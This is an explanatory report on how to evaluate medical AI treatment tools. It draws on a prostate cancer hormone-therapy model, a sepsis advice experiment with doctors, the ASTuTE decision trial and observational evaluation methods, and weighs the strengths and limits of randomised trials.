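A treatment rule needs a *predictive* marker, which identifies patients whom a treatment helps more. A *prognostic* marker identifies patients who will do badly. The *treatment-by-marker interaction* tests whether a marker is predictive by comparing the treatment's effect between the two groups the marker defines. A significant effect in one group and a non-significant effect in the other doesn't show that the marker is predictive, because the second group may be too small to show a real benefit. Here the ratio of the two groups' hazard ratios is 0.34/0.92 = 0.37. The published intervals imply a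 range of roughly 0.18 to 0.78, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference.

The same figures give the metastasis rate under the rule "hormone therapy only for men the model selects": (0.34 × 4.0%) + (0.66 × 7.4%) = 6.2%.

| Rule | Share of men who get hormone therapy | Metastasis within 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 0% | 9.8% |
| Treat 34% of men at random | 34% | 8.5% |
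| Treat the men the model selects | 34% | 6.2% |
| Treat everybody | 100% | 5.9% |

Compared with treating everybody, the rule would spare two-thirds of men the side effects but lead to about three extra metastases per 1,000 men, though the true number could be anywhere from zero to 24. Spratt and colleagues conclude that most men at intermediate risk did not benefit from hormone therapy, which is a firmer conclusion than these numbers support.

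The result also depends on which outcome is measured. The interaction was not significant for overall survival (p = 0.23) or for survival without metastasis (p = 0.31). Prostate cancer caused only 22% of the deaths in the test group, so a difference in overall survival would be hard to detect. That is a good reason to train the model on metastasis, but these results don't show whether following its advice affects how long men live.

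Researchers have since tested related models on other randomised trials. *Development and Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Digital Pathology Biomarker* (Armstrong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examined which men with high-risk cancer need 28 months of hormone therapy rather than four. In a trial of 1,192 men, the longer course reduced the 15-year risk of metastasis by 14 percentage points among the men the model selected, but did not reduce it among the rest (interaction p = 0.04). *Multimodal Artificial Intelligence Prediction of Abiraterone Efficacy* (Parker, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from 1,137 men in two STAMPEDE trials in which some men also received abiraterone, a further hormone-blocking drug. Abiraterone raised five-year survival without metastasis from 62% to 81% among men with the highest AI risk scores, and from 82% to 84% among the others (interaction p =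 0.02).

Neither p-value is strong evidence alone, but three positive results in different trials are harder to dismiss. Artera helped to fund the abiraterone study, according to the Institute of Cancer Research. The review *Advances in Precision Diagnostics and Personalized Therapeutics for Prostate Cancer* (2026) adds that researchers often run such analyses after a trial ends, and that the patients whose tissue is available may not represent everyone. In RTOG 9408, 380 of the 1,974 men were missing from the test. Their absence should not bias the comparison between arms, because the biopsies came before treatment, but it can make the results less applicable to other men.

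Official descriptions of Artera's prostate test emphasise prognosis. The FDA's letter on the software describes 10-year risks of metastasis and death from prostate cancer, for use in "prognostic risk-based decisions". Where Artera's website cited the NCCN guidelines in October 2026, it also called the test prognostic.

Doctors also now often use higher doses of radiotherapy than in the trials the model learned from, so hormone therapy may add less benefit. Decipher, a rival test based on gene activity, predicted the benefit of hormone therapy in RTOG 0815, a randomised trial with higher doses, according to The Cancer Letter's *Decipher prostate test predicts benefit from adding hormone therapy to radiation* (2026). That analysis was also retrospective.

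### Sepsis advice that looked better than doctors

In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (October 2026), Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues used past records to estimate the value of an AI system, then tested its advice on doctors in a randomised experiment. For each four-hour block, the system finds the 100 most similar moments in other patients' records, divides them among 12 combinations of fluids and vasopressors, and recommends the combination with the lowest death rate. This method is open to two problems described earlier, confounding by indication and picking a treatment that did well by chance.

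The retrospective result was nevertheless good. In 6,928 patients kept out of training, the value of following the system was estimated by weighted importance sampling to be 2.97 points higher than that of the doctors' decisions (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 4.61). The score gave 15 points for survival and −15 for death, plus small amounts for changes in organ function. If the whole gain came from preventing deaths, there would be roughly ten fewer deaths per 100 patients. That would be a remarkable benefit from a system that agreed with the doctors on fluids 68% of the time and on vasopressors 90% of the time.

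The advantage disappeared in most kinds of complex case:

| Patients | Number | AI value minus doctors' value | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6,928 | +2.97 | 1.22 to 4.61 |
| Abnormal results in at least five body systems or test groups | 1,465 | −2.98 | −6.24 to 1.38 |
| Plausible treatments very different from one another | 2,767 | −1.43 | −4.21 to 1.83 |
| At least four plausible treatments | 1,104 | −1.70 | −4.97 to 3.72 |
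| Severe organ failure | 1,819 | +2.37 | −1.28 to 5.37 |

The system was not significantly worse than doctors in any of these groups. But its result was significantly worse for patients with many abnormal results or very different options than for other patients. Advice is most useful to doctors in such cases, since guidelines already cover the simpler ones.

The researchers then recruited 228 American critical care doctors for a preregistered experiment, whose plan they had published in advance. Each doctor chose treatments for four to six complex cases based on real patients' records. The researchers randomly assigned doctors to see a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. They withheld the advice for one randomly selected case per doctor to measure unaided decisions. Five sepsis experts had already rated every option without seeing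 the AI's output, and a choice counted as optimal if it had the top rating for that case.

| Advice | Optimal choices by doctors | Expected if doctors had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| Recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

The evidence that the advice helped is weak. Doctors who saw a single recommendation did significantly better than those who saw options to avoid, but no format was significantly better than no advice. The researchers preregistered an analysis of the experts' full seven-point ratings, but the main text instead reports the share of optimal choices because that is easier to interpret. On the preregistered measure, the difference between the two formats was only just significant (p = 0.049), and the estimated advantage of a recommendation over no advice was smaller.

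The study shows more clearly that doctors did far better than the recommendations they received. When the advice was poor, they chose a neighbouring option in 39% of decisions, for example by accepting the recommended fluids but changing the vasopressors. Without advice, they chose such options in 26% of decisions, though the difference could be chance. They were also more likely to choose the exact recommendation when they saw it than when they didn't (27% against 8%), with no significant difference between good and poor advice. The researchers added this analysis after collecting the data, so the explanation is plausible but needs a separate test.

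The experiment measured decisions, not patient outcomes. No patient received a treatment because of it, and "optimal" meant what a panel of experts preferred. For 28 of the 88 options, the experts' initial ratings differed by more than three points out of seven, and they had to agree on a score through discussion. Random assignment made the comparison between formats fair, but it can't show that the panel was right.

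### Trials of the tool itself

RTOG 9408, a trial of hormone therapy, can show what would happen if every man received the treatment the model recommends, but not whether doctors would look at the recommendation or patients would accept it. A trial of the tool itself randomly assigns patients, doctors or hospitals to care with or without the tool and compares patients' outcomes.

Such trials can need tens of thousands of patients. If the invented clinic's doctors always followed a tool that recommended treatments using the best rule, survival would rise from 63% to 65%. A trial would need about 9,000 patients with the tool and 9,000 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting this gain. If the doctors followed the tool in only half the cases where they disagreed with it, survival would rise by one percentage point, and each group would need about 36,000 patients.

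A trial can be smaller if it records both the doctor's choice and the tool's recommendation, then randomises only the patients for whom they differ. In the clinic, that is one patient in five. Among these patients, 65% would survive on the tool's choice and 55% on the doctor's, so the trial would need about 370 patients per group. The clinic would have to assess about 3,700 patients to find enough for both groups. The trial would also show whether doctors had good reasons that the database lacks, because their choices would then do better. It would not show how often doctors follow the tool.

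ASTuTE, a recent cancer trial at 28 Australian centres, studies how Artera's test changes decisions about hormone therapy. *Artificial Intelligence impact on decision-making regarding short-term ADT with prostate radiotherapy* (Wegener, Ng and colleagues, 2026) reports on the first 200 of a planned 800 men. Each man and his doctor made a joint decision before the test and another after seeing the results.

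The decision changed for 55 men (27.5%). Of the 74 who had planned to have hormone therapy, 52 decided against it, while only three of the other 126 decided to have it. Even among the 30 men whom the test identified as likely to benefit, 17 ended up without hormone therapy. Most of those 17 had a low predicted risk of metastasis, so they had little to gain in absolute terms. A rule that ignored the size of the absolute benefit would not reflect how the men valued the treatment.

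Wegener and colleagues report that 85.5% of final decisions matched the test's prediction of whether hormone therapy would help. But a test that always predicted no benefit would have matched 87.5%, because 175 of the 200 men ended up without hormone therapy. The rise in agreement is more informative. Only 63% of decisions made before the test matched its later prediction.

ASTuTE has no control group, however. Some men might have changed their minds after a second conversation even without a test, and doctors may have been readier to omit the drugs because they were taking part in a study. The trial is a partnership with Artera, and its funder is a private cancer care company that employs many of the researchers. The trial has no results yet on metastasis, survival or quality of life, so nobody knows whether the 52 men who gave up hormone therapy made a better choice.

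### Records from hospitals that use the tool

Hospitals often introduce a tool without a trial, so evaluators have to rely on routine records. *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divides the process into three steps: a doctor considers the tool's recommendation, the doctor decides on a treatment, and the patient receives it or doesn't. Evaluators can learn more or less from the records depending on which of these steps they cover.

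| Situation | What evaluators can learn | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital has not introduced the tool | What the tool would have recommended, and how patients fared without it | How doctors would have responded |
| Hospital uses the tool and records each use | Which decisions involved the tool | Often, what the doctor intended before the patient accepted or refused |
| Hospital uses the tool but does not record each use | What the tool would have recommended, and what patients received | Which decisions involved the tool at all |

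In the third situation, agreement is especially easy to misread. If the invented clinic installed a tool that recommends the best rule and no doctor opened it, 80% of treatments would still match its advice, because the doctors were already choosing those treatments. A mismatch is also ambiguous, since the doctor may have overruled the tool or the patient may have refused the treatment. Even a log entry may show only that the recommendation appeared on a screen.

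Two hospitals can also follow the same tool equally often with different results. In an example from Yang and colleagues, the tool recommends treatment for everyone, but treatment prevents a bad outcome in 20 of every 100 patients in one half of the population and does nothing for the other half. If doctors follow the advice for 90% of the first half and 50% of the second, overall adherence is 70%. If those two percentages are swapped, adherence is still 70%, but four more patients in every 100 overall have a bad outcome.

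Evaluators therefore have to state which version of care they are valuing. The off-policy estimates in the previous section assume that doctors always follow the rule and patients always receive the treatment. A hospital usually needs to know what happens when doctors can modify the advice and patients don't always receive the treatment. Yang and colleagues define these comparisons but leave open how to estimate them. Even detailed logs would not remove confounding. If doctors open the tool mainly for difficult cases, those patients will tend to do worse than others even if the tool helps them.

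### Objections to trials as a standard

Kaul and Khurshid want medical AI benchmarks to include data from randomised experiments, but trials have their own weaknesses, such as narrow eligibility. In RTOG 9408, 92% of the men in the test group were at or near full physical function. If a trial includes some frail patients, an evaluator can give them more weight. For example, if 80% of the invented clinic's trial patients were fit, the best rule would appear to have a value of 74%, and reweighting to equal numbers of fit and frail patients would correct this to 65%. But if the trial excluded frail patients, reweighting could not help. A would beat B by 10 points in the trial, and a hospital might wrongly give A to everyone.

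Critics also object that trials report average effects, while doctors treat individuals. The coin-toss trial in the clinic would show 60% survival on both drugs, so its headline result would be that the choice doesn't matter. The objection is fair to that result, but the same data also show that the best rule for choosing a drug achieves 65%. Evaluators need each patient's records to calculate this, not just the published averages.

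Low statistical power is harder to overcome. With two subgroups of equal size, the difference between their treatment effects is twice as uncertain as the overall effect. Detecting a difference as large as the overall effect therefore takes about four times as many patients. Researchers who search many subgroups will also find some differences by chance. Testing one fixed model, as Spratt and colleagues did, avoids that search, and combining trials can supply more patients. Small benefits for rare types of patient will often remain undetectable, but these patients are also rare in treatment records, where confounding adds to the uncertainty.

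A new trial with 15 years of follow-up is expensive and may be out of date when it ends. Scanning stored biopsy slides from a finished trial is much cheaper, but old trials provide evidence only about the treatments they compared, and many AI systems recommend treatments that no suitable trial has tested.

Doctors cannot ethically withhold at random a treatment they know saves lives just to check whether a model is right to recommend it. The earlier trials that established the benefit can usually support the recommendation instead. Randomising patients is easier to defend when a treatment is still in doubt, and disagreement between a careful doctor and a well-tested model may be a sign of doubt. A trial of the tool raises fewer ethical difficulties, because doctors in both groups can still choose the treatment they think best.
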